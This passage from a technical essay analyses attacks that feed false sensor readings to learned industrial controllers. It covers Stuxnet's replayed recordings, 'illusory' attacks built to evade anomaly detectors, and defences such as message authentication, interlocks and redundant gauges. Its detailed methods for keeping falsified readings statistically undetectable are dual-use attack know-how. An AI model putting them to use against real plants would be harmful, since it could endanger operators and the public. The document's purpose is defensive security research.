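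The residual does not include the true state x, so the alarm depends only on how well the attacker's model matches the real plant, even when the plant is close to bursting. This is the main argument for measuring attacks by detectability. This argument assumes that the detector has an accurate model of the plant. A controller trained by Q-learning has no such model, so Rani and Franceschetti base their test on Q-values.

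### Stuxnet's recorded readings

The best-known replay attack is Stuxnet, malware that targeted the gas centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The controllers there ran fixed programs, but a replay attack would work the same way on learned policies.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses Stuxnet's code together with the design of the plant it attacked. An early version infected Siemens controllers, each of which operated the valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges. The malware placed itself between the controller's own program and its electrical inputs and outputs. Until the attack began, it passed the signals through. Then it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop. The legitimate program kept running on the old readings, but its commands no longer had any effect, and the control-room screens showed normal operation. Meanwhile,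 the malware closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, which raised the pressure.

*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, independently describes the same recording of 21 snapshots taken one second apart. The code waited to record until the plant had settled into steady operation, which could take about 30 days. One stage of the attack could last just over two hours, long enough to repeat the recording about 350 times. Measurement noise rarely repeats exactly for that long, so a program that checked for repetition might have exposed the attack.

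Langner's account suggests that the attackers did less damage than they could have in order to stay hidden. If they had let the pressure keep rising, the gas would have solidified and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The code instead monitored the pressure and the centrifuges closely, and Langner infers that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early, perhaps not even during the attack.

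The later version of Stuxnet fits this view less well. It raised the rotor speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed the rotors almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Langner found that it did not replay recordings as the early version had, although many accounts say it did. It suspended the legitimate program, so the last normal speeds stayed in the controller's memory, where monitoring software would have read them. He considers this version much less stealthy, since staff could have heard the centrifuges slow down, and speculates that the attackers no longer cared much about discovery. The risk of detection may therefore restrain an attacker at one stage of a campaign but not at another. It is also unclear whether the early, careful version achieved its aim.

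### A limit on the whole sequence of readings

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022; final version presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024) turned the risk of detection into a precise limit on attacks against reinforcement learning. The 2022 draft shows the problem with ordinary attacks through the example of a cart that balances a pole. Under a standard budgeted attack, the cart appears to jump sideways from one image to the next, which no real cart could do, so the sequence reveals the attack even though each image might look normal on its own.

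The limit therefore applies to the trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of observations and actions from the controller's side. Without an attacker, the observations are the true states, and the probability of a trajectory is

ρ = p(o₀) · π(a₀ | o₀) · P(o₁ | o₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | o₀, a₀, o₁) · …

where p gives the probabilities of the starting states and π may use everything the controller has received so far. Under an attack ν, the true states are hidden from the controller. Adding up the probabilities of all the hidden state sequences that could lie behind a given trajectory produces a second distribution, ρ_ν. An ε-illusory attack is the rule ν that minimises the controller's expected return subject to

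KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε

The KL divergence on the left is the average of log(ρ/ρ_ν) over trajectories from normal operation. Franzmeyer and colleagues chose it because it limits every possible detector that works from the observations and actions, including detectors that nobody has built yet. If α is the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing an attack, then

α · log[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) · log[(1 − α)/β] ≤ KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν)

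A detector that raises a false alarm 3 per cent of the time can catch at most about 6 per cent of attacks when the divergence is 0.01 (using natural logarithms). The maximum rises to about 17 per cent at a divergence of 0.1 and about 69 per cent at 1.

Because ε covers the whole trajectory, small inconsistencies add up. If each false reading adds 0.001 to the divergence and the controller takes a reading every minute, the total after a day is 1.44, and an ideal detector could catch about 80 per cent of such attacks. To stay hidden for months in a plant that runs continuously, an attacker has to keep the divergence added by each reading very close to zero.

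### Perfect attacks

When ε is zero, the two distributions are identical and no detector of this kind can do better than guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack that achieves this while altering at least some readings a perfect illusory attack. It is possible only if the plant has some randomness. If the starting state and every later step were certain, the controller could predict every reading exactly, and any false reading would be detectable.

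Suppose the water tank is equally likely to be at 41 or 59 per cent when the controller starts up. The attacker reports 41 when the level is 59 and 59 when it is 41, and then sends readings that rise by two points when the controller runs the pump and fall by one when it doesn't. The controller sees the tank start at each level half the time and then behave exactly as it should.

If the true level is 59, the controller reads 41 and runs the pump until the reading reaches 51, when the true level is 69. The reading then settles into a cycle of 49, 51 and 50 while the true level cycles through 67, 69 and 68, above the permitted band. If the true level starts at 41, it ends up between 31 and 33. The return drops from 100 to 0 in the first case and to 1 in the second. The same controller withstands any shift of up to 8 points, but here the readings are always off by 18.

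The attacker in this example doesn't change the commands, so the gap never exceeds 18 points and the tank doesn't overflow. The attacker also needs a restart, or some other moment of real uncertainty about the level, to introduce the gap without leaving a trace.

### Balancing the lies

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the cost of staying hidden with an even smaller problem. The environment starts in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. The controller observes the state, chooses one of two actions, receives a reward, and the episode ends. Without an attacker, it chooses correctly and its expected return is 1. If a wrong action earns nothing, the returns that Franzmeyer and colleagues give imply that the right action earns 2 in the first state and 1/2 in the second:

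1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1

An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the return to 0, but also makes the controller observe the first state two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Over 300 episodes, that is about 200 observations of the first state instead of about 100, which is easy to notice.

To keep the frequencies unchanged, the attacker must turn the first state into the second as often as the second into the first. The second state occurs twice as often, so the attacker can lie every time the true state is the first and half the time when it is the second. The controller then observes the first state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the second with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, exactly as before. It now earns a reward only when the true state is the second and the attacker reports it correctly:

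2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6

| Attack | How often the controller observes the first state | How often it observes the second | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Always lie | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Perfect illusory attack | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Between these extremes, the attacker can trade some secrecy for more damage. Always lying in the first state and lying 70 per cent of the time in the second lowers the return to 0.1, with a divergence of about 0.04.

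Even in the perfect attack, the rewards would show that something is wrong, since the controller earns a sixth of what it should. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the controller can't check its rewards independently during operation. This is realistic for a plant that calculates its performance from the same sensor readings. A plant that also measures its output some other way, such as by weighing the finished product, has evidence that the attack does not alter.

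### Training an illusory attacker

As with budgeted attacks, finding the best stealthy attack means solving a Markov decision process. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that this holds whether the attacker alters states, observations, actions or rewards. In the illusory framework, the attacker must also track everything the victim has seen, because each new reading must be consistent with the earlier ones.

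Franzmeyer and colleagues train their attacker with a method known as dual ascent, which treats detectability as a cost and adjusts its price, λ:

1. Run the controller under the current attack and estimate the divergence.
2. Update the attacker's neural network to lower the controller's return plus λ times the amount by which the divergence exceeds ε.
3. Raise λ if the divergence is above ε, and lower it, though never below zero, if the divergence is below ε.
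4. Repeat.

On the one-step problem, where the software could calculate the divergence exactly, this worked as intended. The divergence stayed within ε, and the attack did more damage as ε increased, until it did as much as the attacker who always lies.

The divergence is very difficult to estimate on larger problems. With a standard statistical estimator and 17 dimensions, halving the error takes about 38 times as many samples. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore used a simpler measure, the squared difference between each false reading and what the plant's dynamics predict from the previous false reading and the controller's action, averaged over the last 50 steps. This is almost the same as the squared residual in the control engineers' test. As a result, the mathematical cap on detection does not cover the learned attacks in the experiments below, and the evidence that they are hard to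 detect comes from tests against one particular detector.

### Tests against an automatic detector

The experiments used four standard simulated tasks: CartPole, the walking robots Hopper and HalfCheetah, and Pendulum, in which the controller swings a pendulum upright and holds it there. For each combination of task and attack, Franzmeyer and colleagues ran 200 episodes with each of 5 random seeds.

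Their detector learns a model of normal behaviour from episodes without an attack and gives each new step an anomaly score. A CUSUM rule adds up the deviations over time and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that about 3 per cent of normal episodes caused a false alarm.

The comparison attacker was the learned one that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, which ignores detection. It and the learned illusory attacker both had a budget of 0.2, after scaling the observations by their largest absolute value. The perfect attack had a budget of 1 and needed no training. It mirrored the starting state, much as in the tank example, and then sent readings from a simulation of the plant. Each cell gives the controller's average return, followed by the share of episodes in which the detector raised an alarm.

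| Task | No attack | Ordinary learned attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 / 3.2% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 3.6% | −1,205 / 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500 / 3.2% | 9.3 / 100% | 11.0 / 3.7% | 30.1 / 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3.1% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 / 2.8% | −762 / 95.6% | −261 / 1.6% | 679 / 3.1% |

The ordinary attack did the most damage on every task, but the detector caught it almost every time. The illusory attacks were nearly as damaging on CartPole and still serious on most other tasks, and they caused about as many alarms as normal operation. The perfect attack, which is designed to produce believable readings rather than the most harmful ones, was weakest on Hopper, where it lowered the return by only 29 per cent.

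Even with the budget lowered to 0.05, the detector caught the ordinary attack in 76 to 100 per cent of episodes, compared with 0 to 1.5 per cent for the illusory attack. Small changes to each reading can therefore be easy to detect across the sequence, which supports the argument that the size of a change is a poor measure of stealth.

On HalfCheetah, the learned illusory attack caused fewer alarms than normal operation did, probably because training penalised every departure from the predicted reading, which made the false readings follow the model more closely than the real ones did. A detector that also looked for readings with too little variation, like Khojasteh and colleagues' two-sided test, might have caught the attack. None of the published tests used a detector trained on examples of illusory attacks.

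Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the combined effect of damage and detection by counting the damage as zero in any episode the detector flagged. By this measure, the ordinary attacks achieved almost nothing and the illusory attacks scored much higher. The measure assumes that an alarm always comes in time and that the controller has something safe to do next. In CartPole, the controller earns one point for each step that the pole stays up, so a return of 9.3 means that the pole fell after about nine steps. An alarm would have had to come sooner to prevent the fall, and the reported detection rates don't show when the alarms came.

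Evidence from a power system also suggests that a detector needs to examine the changes between readings. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a statistical test could not distinguish the false observations produced by a tightly limited attack from genuine ones, but the same test on the differences between successive observations did not rule out detection. Staying hidden also greatly reduced how much the attacker could change.

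Adaptations of this idea do not always keep its emphasis on sequences. *CIVA* (2026), which studies attacks on camera-based controllers with learned internal simulations, describes an "illusory" attack that penalises an altered image for differing from a predicted one. The attack applies this penalty to one image at a time and also sets a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. Its results therefore do not cover an attacker limited only by the need to keep the whole sequence consistent.

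### Tests on people

Many plants have operators watching them, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the attacks. They showed short videos of Pendulum and CartPole to ten graduate-level students who did not know the purpose of the study. The students first watched a normal example of each task, then judged whether the system in each later clip was the same as in the example.

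| Clips | Share marked as different |
|---|---|
| No attack | 34.2% |
| Ordinary learned attack | 81.4% |
| Minimum-norm attack (CartPole only) | 83.3% |
| ε-illusory attack | 32.4% |

The students flagged the ordinary attacks much more often than the normal clips, but there was no statistically significant difference in how often they flagged the illusory and normal clips. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The CartPole clips were also only 10 frames long, and the students wrongly flagged a third of the normal clips. An experienced operator who watches the same process for hours every day has a much better chance of noticing something odd, and may also hear or smell it.

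### Robustness training at larger budgets

Supporters of detection limits can also support worst-case training. Franzmeyer and colleagues propose combining a robust policy, which handles small changes to the sensor readings, with a detector, which catches large changes and triggers a fallback. Illusory attacks matter because they can be too large for the policy to handle while remaining consistent enough to evade the detector.

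To find out how far robust policies can go, the group tested two defences from the previous section against ordinary attacks: policy smoothing and training with a learned adversary (ATLA), which they call adversarial pretraining. They report these average improvements over an undefended controller:

| Defence | Small budget | Budget of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 61% | 15% |
| Adversarial pretraining | 10% | 8% |

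The paper gives the small budget as 0.02 in the description of the test but as 0.05 in the results and appendix. The 61 per cent figure also needs caution. The appendix lists an adversary score for each attack, where a higher score means more damage. Against the ordinary learned attack at a budget of 0.05, smoothing lowered the score from 85 to 50 per cent, an improvement of 35 points. Against the minimum-norm attack, the score rose from 3 to 64 per cent, which is 61 points worse. The other three figures in the table match the scores for the learned attack.

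Even excluding the 61 per cent result, smoothing helped less at the larger budget. It lowered the learned attack's score from 87 to 72 per cent and did not affect the minimum-norm attack. Adversarial pretraining helped little at either budget. An attacker who can make large changes therefore keeps most of the advantage against these two defences, at least on the tasks tested.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect a robust policy alone to solve the problem. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that a controller under an illusory attack faces a decision problem whose hidden state includes the entire history of readings and actions. That history grows without limit, so finding the controller's best policy is intractable in general, even if the attacker's rule is known.

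### What the attacker and the controller need

All of these experiments were simulated, and the attacker had considerable advantages. It had access to the exact dynamics of each environment, could change every number in the observation, and trained for four million steps against a controller that did not adapt. Franzmeyer and colleagues also adjusted ε to the detector's measured sensitivity on each task. An attacker at a real plant would have to learn the dynamics by eavesdropping and guess the detector's sensitivity.

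The model also makes demanding assumptions about the controller's side. A detector limits an attacker only if somebody has installed it and an alarm leads to an action that makes the plant safer. A chemical plant may be able to hand control to an operator or shut down in stages, but an aircraft can't stop in flight. Where there is no safe fallback, or where the damage takes only seconds, an attacker may accept being detected, and the most harmful attack may again be the crude one.

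A perfect attack produces readings with exactly the same statistics as normal operation, so a better detector does not help if it uses only those readings. Evidence of the attack has to come from something the attacker does not control, such as a separately wired gauge on the tank. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend securing the observation channel and the hardware as well as improving detectors.

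## The case for protecting the channel and restricting the controller

A separately wired gauge works without a model of the attacker. It shows the true level whether the main reading is wrong by 2 points or by 60, and whether the cause is an attack, a worn sensor or a loose cable. Plant engineers have long relied on this kind of protection because any controller can fail, and that includes a learned policy. They try to block false messages, and they also make sure that no single controller can cause a disaster if some get through.

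The argument for restricting the controller is especially strong. Suppose a switch with its own sensor cuts the pump's power when the tank passes 90 per cent full. As long as the switch works, the pump can't overfill the tank, whatever readings the policy receives and whatever commands it sends. Neither worst-case training nor a detector that relies on the falsified readings can guarantee this.

### Authenticated messages

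A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that lets a receiver check where a message came from and whether anyone altered it. In the definition in *Perfect message authentication codes are robust to small deviations* (2025), the sender and receiver share a secret key k. The sender computes a tag t = S(k, m) from the key and the message m, then sends both m and t. The receiver runs a checking algorithm and rejects the message if the tag fails the check.

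For the water tank, this works as follows:

1. The gauge and the controller each store the same key.
2. The gauge sends "59 per cent, message 1,204" with a tag computed from the whole text.
3. An attacker changes 59 to 40 but has no key, so the attacker has to guess the new tag. With a 64-bit tag, a guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts.
4. The controller finds that the tag doesn't match and discards the message.

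A digital signature does the same job with two keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking, so a device that can check messages can't forge them. In *Communication Authenticity* (2020), MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, lists both methods as protection against man-in-the-middle attacks.

The sequence number stops replays, which the tag alone can't do because a replayed message still has a valid tag. The controller accepts only numbers higher than the last one it received, and the attacker can't renumber an old message without invalidating its tag.

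An attacker can still hold back genuine messages and deliver them late in the right order. If every reading arrives ten minutes late, the controller that runs the pump when the level is below 50 per cent reacts ten minutes late, and the level swings between about 40 and 70 per cent. A timestamp exposes the delay if the two devices' clocks agree. The attacker can also block the messages, so the controller needs a rule for missing readings, such as stopping the pump after three.

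### A compromised sender

A valid tag proves only that a device with the key sent the message. If an attacker controls the gauge's electronics, the gauge will attach a valid tag and the next sequence number to any level reading the attacker chooses.

The same problem arises further along the route. In the Yokogawa system described in the first section, authentication on the OPC link would stop an attacker from altering readings between the DCS and the Control AI Station. But if someone falsifies a reading before it reaches the field control station, the system will send the false value over the OPC link with valid authentication. A gateway that adds authentication tags for an older PLC will likewise authenticate anything altered between the PLC and the gateway. Authenticating network messages would not have exposed Stuxnet's replay either, because the replay took place inside the controller.

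If ten gauges share one key, an attacker who extracts it from one gauge can forge readings from all ten. Protection begins at the device that computes the authentication tag, so covering the whole route to the controller requires a sensor that can compute the tag itself and keep its own key secret.

### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, an international series of industrial security standards, divides a plant's network into zones of equipment with similar security needs, connected by controlled paths called conduits. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, explains in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that equipment may communicate only where the owner has explicitly allowed it.

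A learned controller could have its own zone, with a conduit that lets it read specified measurements and write to two valves. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal bodies recommend permissions this specific in *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment.

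Zones can keep an attacker who has broken into the office network away from the sensor channel, but they don't stop false readings from an attacker who is already inside the zone or controls a device allowed to communicate through the conduit. CISA also warns that people can bridge air gaps and misconfigure the virtual networks that separate zones.

Equipment at the boundary can check the data as well as the sender. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends rules that admit only expected formats and values. Such a check would reject a tank level of 140 per cent but accept a false reading of 40 per cent.

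A data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, gives stronger separation. It suits software that only monitors a plant. A controller that moves valves also has to send commands, so a single diode can't isolate it.

### Command limits, independent sensors and interlocks

The water tank's controller runs the pump whenever the reading is below 50 per cent. Three attacks on the tank show what the remaining measures can do. In the first, the attacker holds the reading at 40 when the true level is 59, so the pump runs continuously. In the second, the attacker holds it at 60 when the true level is 41, so the pump stays off. In the third, the true level starts at 59 and the attacker lowers every reading by 18 points.

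| Measure | Held at 40 | Held at 60 | 18 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tank overflows in the 21st minute | Tank is empty after 41 minutes | Level settles at 67 to 69 |
| Pump may run for at most 10 minutes in any 20 | Tank overflows in the 66th minute | No effect | No effect |
| Interlock with its own sensor stops the pump above 90 | Pump stops in the 16th minute | No effect | No effect |
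| The same interlock, using the falsified reading | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Second gauge, with an alarm if the two differ by more than 4 points | Immediate alarm | Immediate alarm | Immediate alarm |

The command limit delays the overflow by 45 minutes, which helps only if someone notices in that time. A stricter limit of 10 minutes in any 30 would prevent the overflow at normal demand, because the pump would then add exactly as much water as customers use. But it would leave no spare capacity, so any lasting rise in demand would drain the tank. Engineers therefore have to leave the controller some freedom, which an attacker can also use.

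A limit on how fast a command may change has a similar weakness. It stops a single false spike in a reading from shutting a valve suddenly, but a false reading that drifts slowly can move the valve just as far in small steps.

An interlock protects the plant only if the attacker has not falsified its reading. The interlock that shares the controller's reading does not trip in any of the three attacks, because the reading never exceeds 60. An attacker who can falsify an interlock's sensor may also report a dangerous level to shut down a healthy plant. If the attacker can reprogram the device that runs the interlock, the interlock no longer guarantees protection, which is a reason to keep safety equipment in a separate zone.

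Even a sound interlock acts only at the limit engineers chose. A second interlock that starts the pump at a low level would deal with the second attack, but the third attack keeps the tank outside its proper band without coming near either limit. On a distillation column, a similar error could waste steam or spoil the product for weeks.

The second gauge is the only measure in the table that detects all three attacks. Its readings need a separate route to the comparison, because an attacker who controls a shared gateway can alter both gauges' readings. A mismatch also doesn't show which gauge is wrong. With three gauges, the controller can use the middle reading, which always lies within the range of the two genuine ones if the attacker controls only one.

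The attacker can still shift the main reading by up to about 4 points without causing an alarm. Worst-case training is useful again because the gauge limits a previously unlimited attacker to small perturbations, which the controller that switches at 50 per cent can withstand.

### Manual fallback

If operators suspect the learned controller, they can switch it off and return to conventional or manual control. How much this helps depends on where the attacker is. If the attacker alters readings on the OPC link, the fallback removes that link from the loop, and the conventional controller uses the true readings in the DCS.

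An attacker between the sensor and the field control station deceives the policy, the conventional controller and the operators, so all three may make the same mistake. Operators need another source of information, such as a local dial or an in-person check of the tank, and a reason to consult it.

### The ENEOS Materials column

The best-documented learned controller in a chemical plant combines several of these restrictions. ENEOS Materials runs it on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in Yokkaichi, Japan. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, described the project at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. This account comes from Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored.

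Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS chose this task because conventional control had not fully solved it, and left conventional controllers in place where they already worked well.

The engineers first built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy on it. They checked the policy's actions against their own knowledge of the process, and retrained it if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, the policy only made recommendations. Operators reviewed each one and typed accepted settings into the DCS.

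The policy then took direct control and ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Over the following year, it coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and daily changes in the feedstock, and used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. It has now been in production for more than four years, including regular shutdowns and maintenance.

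In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits have constrained the policy throughout, and the existing alarms and interlocks have stayed active. Operators can stop the policy and return to conventional control.

This is good evidence of reliability, though it comes from the customer and through the vendor's sponsorship. It doesn't show resistance to attack, because Sakura described no attack on the column and no test with falsified readings. The six-month review could reveal bad decisions based on accurate readings, but operators who see the same false reading that the policy receives may approve the wrong command. The article also doesn't specify which sensors the interlocks use or whether the rule-based limits run on separate equipment.

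### Official guidance

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the US National Security Agency, published joint guidance on AI in industrial control, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance largely supports the plant engineers' approach. The agencies recommend safe operating bounds, thresholds for switching back to non-AI control, and ways to bypass or replace an AI system that fails.

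They are more cautious than ENEOS about autonomy. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. ENEOS's operators can still intervene, but they no longer have to approve each command.

The agencies' advice on data integrity is brief. Plant operators should work with AI developers to ensure that "a data integrity program covers AI systems". Most of the surrounding advice concerns who can access plant data, how vendors use it and how to protect training data. The agencies give no specific procedure for dealing with readings that someone alters on the way to a controller. Their most relevant recommendations are to log the AI system's inputs, watch for manipulation and train staff to check its output against other sensors and their own senses.

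Guidance on industrial networks in general is more specific. NCSC considers authentication and integrity essential in field networks, and wants owners to justify any insecure protocol with a business case. CISA and its federal partners prioritize signing over encryption, because a false tank level is more dangerous in a control system than an eavesdropper reading the true level. They acknowledge that most operational technology (OT) networks have neither signing nor encryption.

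### The cost of cryptography

Small industrial devices have little computing power and often must respond within strict deadlines. In *An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koley, Adhikary and Dey (2021) argue that conventional encryption and MACs therefore require too much computation and communication for most such systems. They propose lightweight detectors instead, but do not measure the overhead of a MAC.

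The objection holds for some signatures on very fast networks. Electrical substations can send a reading every 0.25 milliseconds, and some protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds. Checking an RSA signature, a widely used public-key type, takes several milliseconds, according to *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026). The substation security standard, IEC 62351-6, recommended RSA signatures in 2007 but now uses MACs with a key shared by a group of devices. These MACs are faster but have the shared-key weakness described above.

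MACs take much less computing time. *AMORT-V1* (2026) added one to every cycle of an industrial control program, which raised the median execution time from 0.130 to 5.444 microseconds. The program had to finish each cycle within 10 milliseconds, so the MAC used about 0.05 per cent of that time. The program never missed a deadline in 210,000 cycles across seven configurations.

Those MACs were used to prove the controller's state, not to protect sensor readings, and the processor ran at 1,500 MHz, far faster than the chip in a typical small sensor. A device a hundred times slower would need about half a millisecond. That is too slow for the substation but makes no practical difference to a tank that reports once a minute, or to a column whose operators used to adjust it every 15 minutes. For many processes that learned controllers run today, computing time is a weak reason to leave readings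 unauthenticated.

### Secure protocols in practice

Cost and upkeep are more serious obstacles. MeriTalk reported in February 2026 that CISA had published a study of why plants still use insecure protocols more than two decades after secure versions appeared. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors, including water, energy and chemicals. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, some said upgrading a component could cost as much as the component itself. Most found it hard to manage certificates, the digital documents that tie a public key to a device. They also worried that an expired certificate could make equipment drop a critical safety message.

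Owners who do pay for a secure protocol may still set it up incorrectly. OPC UA, the modern version of the OPC standards that carry readings to Yokogawa's AI station, supports signing and encryption. Each device should keep a trust list of the certificates it accepts. If devices accept any certificate they are offered, an attacker can pose as the server to the client and as the client to the server. The attacker can then read and alter everything the client and server send each other, even though both connections are encrypted.

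*Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba, 2023) describes how Erba and colleagues examined 48 OPC UA implementations. They judged 22 commercial products from their manuals and examined 26 clients and servers built from software libraries, testing those that would run securely.

| Finding | Implementations |
|---|---|
| No security features | 7 |
| Security features, but no trust list or no instructions for setting one up | 11 |
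| Trust list switched off by default | 8 |
| Instructions to exchange certificates over an unprotected connection | 12 |
| Trust list works and the instructions are sound | 10 |

All 12 OPC UA clients with security features had problems that could let a false server deceive them. This matters for a learned controller because software that reads plant data through OPC UA usually acts as the client. The false server could also obtain users' passwords, since the client encrypts them with the attacker's key.

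The manuals show how vendors tell customers to set up their products, which may differ from what careful engineers do. But *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020), an earlier scan of real installations, found poor security settings on 92 per cent of the 1,114 OPC UA servers it could reach over the internet. On 44 per cent of the servers, anyone could read and write values without logging in. Servers exposed to the internet may be less secure than those inside plants, and the figures are six years old.

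Most of these faults have known remedies. Erba recommends filling the trust list before the first connection, using certificates that engineers carry to each device on a USB stick or scan from a printed code. Owners can also sign messages without encrypting them. CISA notes that the messages then stay readable, so an expired certificate need not halt the plant. The controller should still check the signature and raise a warning if it fails, because an attacker can forge any readings the controller accepts without verifying.

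Where old equipment can't support a secure protocol, a gateway can protect its messages from the gateway onward. The wiring between the old device and the gateway remains exposed, so the plant still needs an independent sensor or interlock for any reading that could lead to a disaster if falsified.

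## Whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to an intercepted channel

Many plants have neither authenticated readings nor a second gauge on every tank. In such a plant, the policy's own training may be the only protection against false readings. Worst-case training has raised scores under attack in several benchmarks, but the adversary in those benchmarks differs from an attacker on the channel in almost every respect:

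| | Typical benchmark adversary | Attacker on the sensor channel |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change | At most a fixed amount for each sensor at each step | Any value the message can hold |
| Memory | Usually none, as in the SA-MDP | Can record readings and replay them later |
| Duration | One simulated episode, often a few hundred steps | Minutes to months, with pauses |
| Knowledge | Often the policy's whole network | From a recording to an exact model of the plant; may not know the policy |
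| Access to commands | None | Sometimes complete |
| Fear of detection | None | Usually strong, because an alarm can end the attack |

An attacker who intercepts the channel is stronger than the benchmark adversary in some respects and weaker in others. In Khojasteh and colleagues' model, for example, the attacker can rewrite every message but must avoid setting off an alarm. A policy that withstands the benchmark adversary may therefore still fail against this attacker.

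### A linear example

A very simple plant shows how far apart the two threats are. Its state is a single number, x, which the controller tries to keep at zero. The next state is

x′ = 1.1x + u

where u is the command. Without a command, any deviation grows by 10 per cent at each step. The controller sends u = −0.6y, where y is the reading. This fixed linear rule stands in for a trained policy. With accurate readings, x′ = 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x, so the controller halves any deviation at each step.

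Suppose an attacker adds an error e of at most 0.1 to each reading. Then

x′ = 0.5x − 0.6e

and the size of x′ is at most half the size of x plus 0.06. In the long run, x can't exceed 0.12, because 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.12. The attacker can approach this limit by sending an error of −0.1 every time. No other sequence of errors within the budget does better, even if the attacker has memory and plans the whole sequence in advance.

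An attacker who replays readings from a quiet period, all close to zero, keeps the controller's commands close to zero without altering them directly. The plant then follows x′ = 1.1x, so a true deviation of 0.1 grows to 0.26 after 10 steps, 1.08 after 25 and 10.7 after 49.

Making the controller more robust to small errors doesn't slow the deviation's growth under the replay. If the controller multiplies the reading by −k instead of −0.6, the long-run limit on the deviation under small errors is 0.1k/(k − 0.1) for any k between 0.1 and 1.1. The best choice, k = 1.1, lowers this limit from 0.12 to 0.11. Under the replay, a deviation of 0.1 still passes 10 at the 49th step, because a reading of zero produces a command of zero for any k.

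The same is true of more complicated policies. Add a small random disturbance w to the plant. Like the tank controller, any policy that always gives the same command for the same reading repeats its earlier commands during a replay. The true state and the replayed reading therefore obey the same equation with the same u, and subtracting one from the other gives the gap g between them:

g′ = 1.1g + (w − w₀)

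where w₀ is the disturbance at the time of the recording. The policy has dropped out of the equation. The gap's growth depends on the plant, whose factor here is 1.1. With a factor of 0.9, an existing gap would shrink by 10 per cent a step. The water tank has a factor of 1, so a gap neither grows nor shrinks by itself. If the attacker also rewrites the commands, the policy has no influence on any of these plants and its training makes no difference.

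### Small but conspicuous, large but normal

The example also shows that neither group of attacks contains the other. Suppose the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a detector computes the residual y′ − 1.1y − u. In normal operation, the residual equals the disturbance.

An attacker who alternates between errors of +0.1 and −0.1 stays within the budget, but shifts the residual by 0.21, or 21 standard deviations, in alternating directions, so almost any detector would raise an alarm within a step or two. In the replay, the residuals are the real disturbances from the recording, so they contain nothing abnormal for this detector to pick up unless the recording starts or loops with a jump. By the 49th step, however, the reading is wrong by more than 10, a hundred times the budget.

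Some attacks belong to both groups. An attacker who introduces a constant error of 0.1 very gradually shifts the residual by only 0.01 per step, which a detector such as CUSUM would need time to flag. A replay that starts with a gap of 0.01 also stays within the budget for about 24 steps if the disturbances are negligible.

Training with a larger budget covers larger errors, but the bound on the state grows in proportion. In the example, with errors of up to 10, the state is only guaranteed to stay within 12, which is useless to an engineer who needs to keep it below 1. A larger budget also makes training harder. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that errors accumulate over an episode, so an overly strong attacker can make the task unsolvable and leave the policy nothing to learn from, while a weak one produces little robustness. Franzmeyer and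 colleagues' tests fit this pattern, since smoothing helped much less at a larger budget.

### Brief and sustained errors

How long an error in the sensor readings lasts can matter more than how large it is. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, trained policies to balance a pole on a cart, then added errors of different shapes to the observations. An error that lasted only two steps had no significant effect on any of the four main policies, even when it was very large. But all four quickly lost control as the size of a repeating sawtooth or triangle wave increased.

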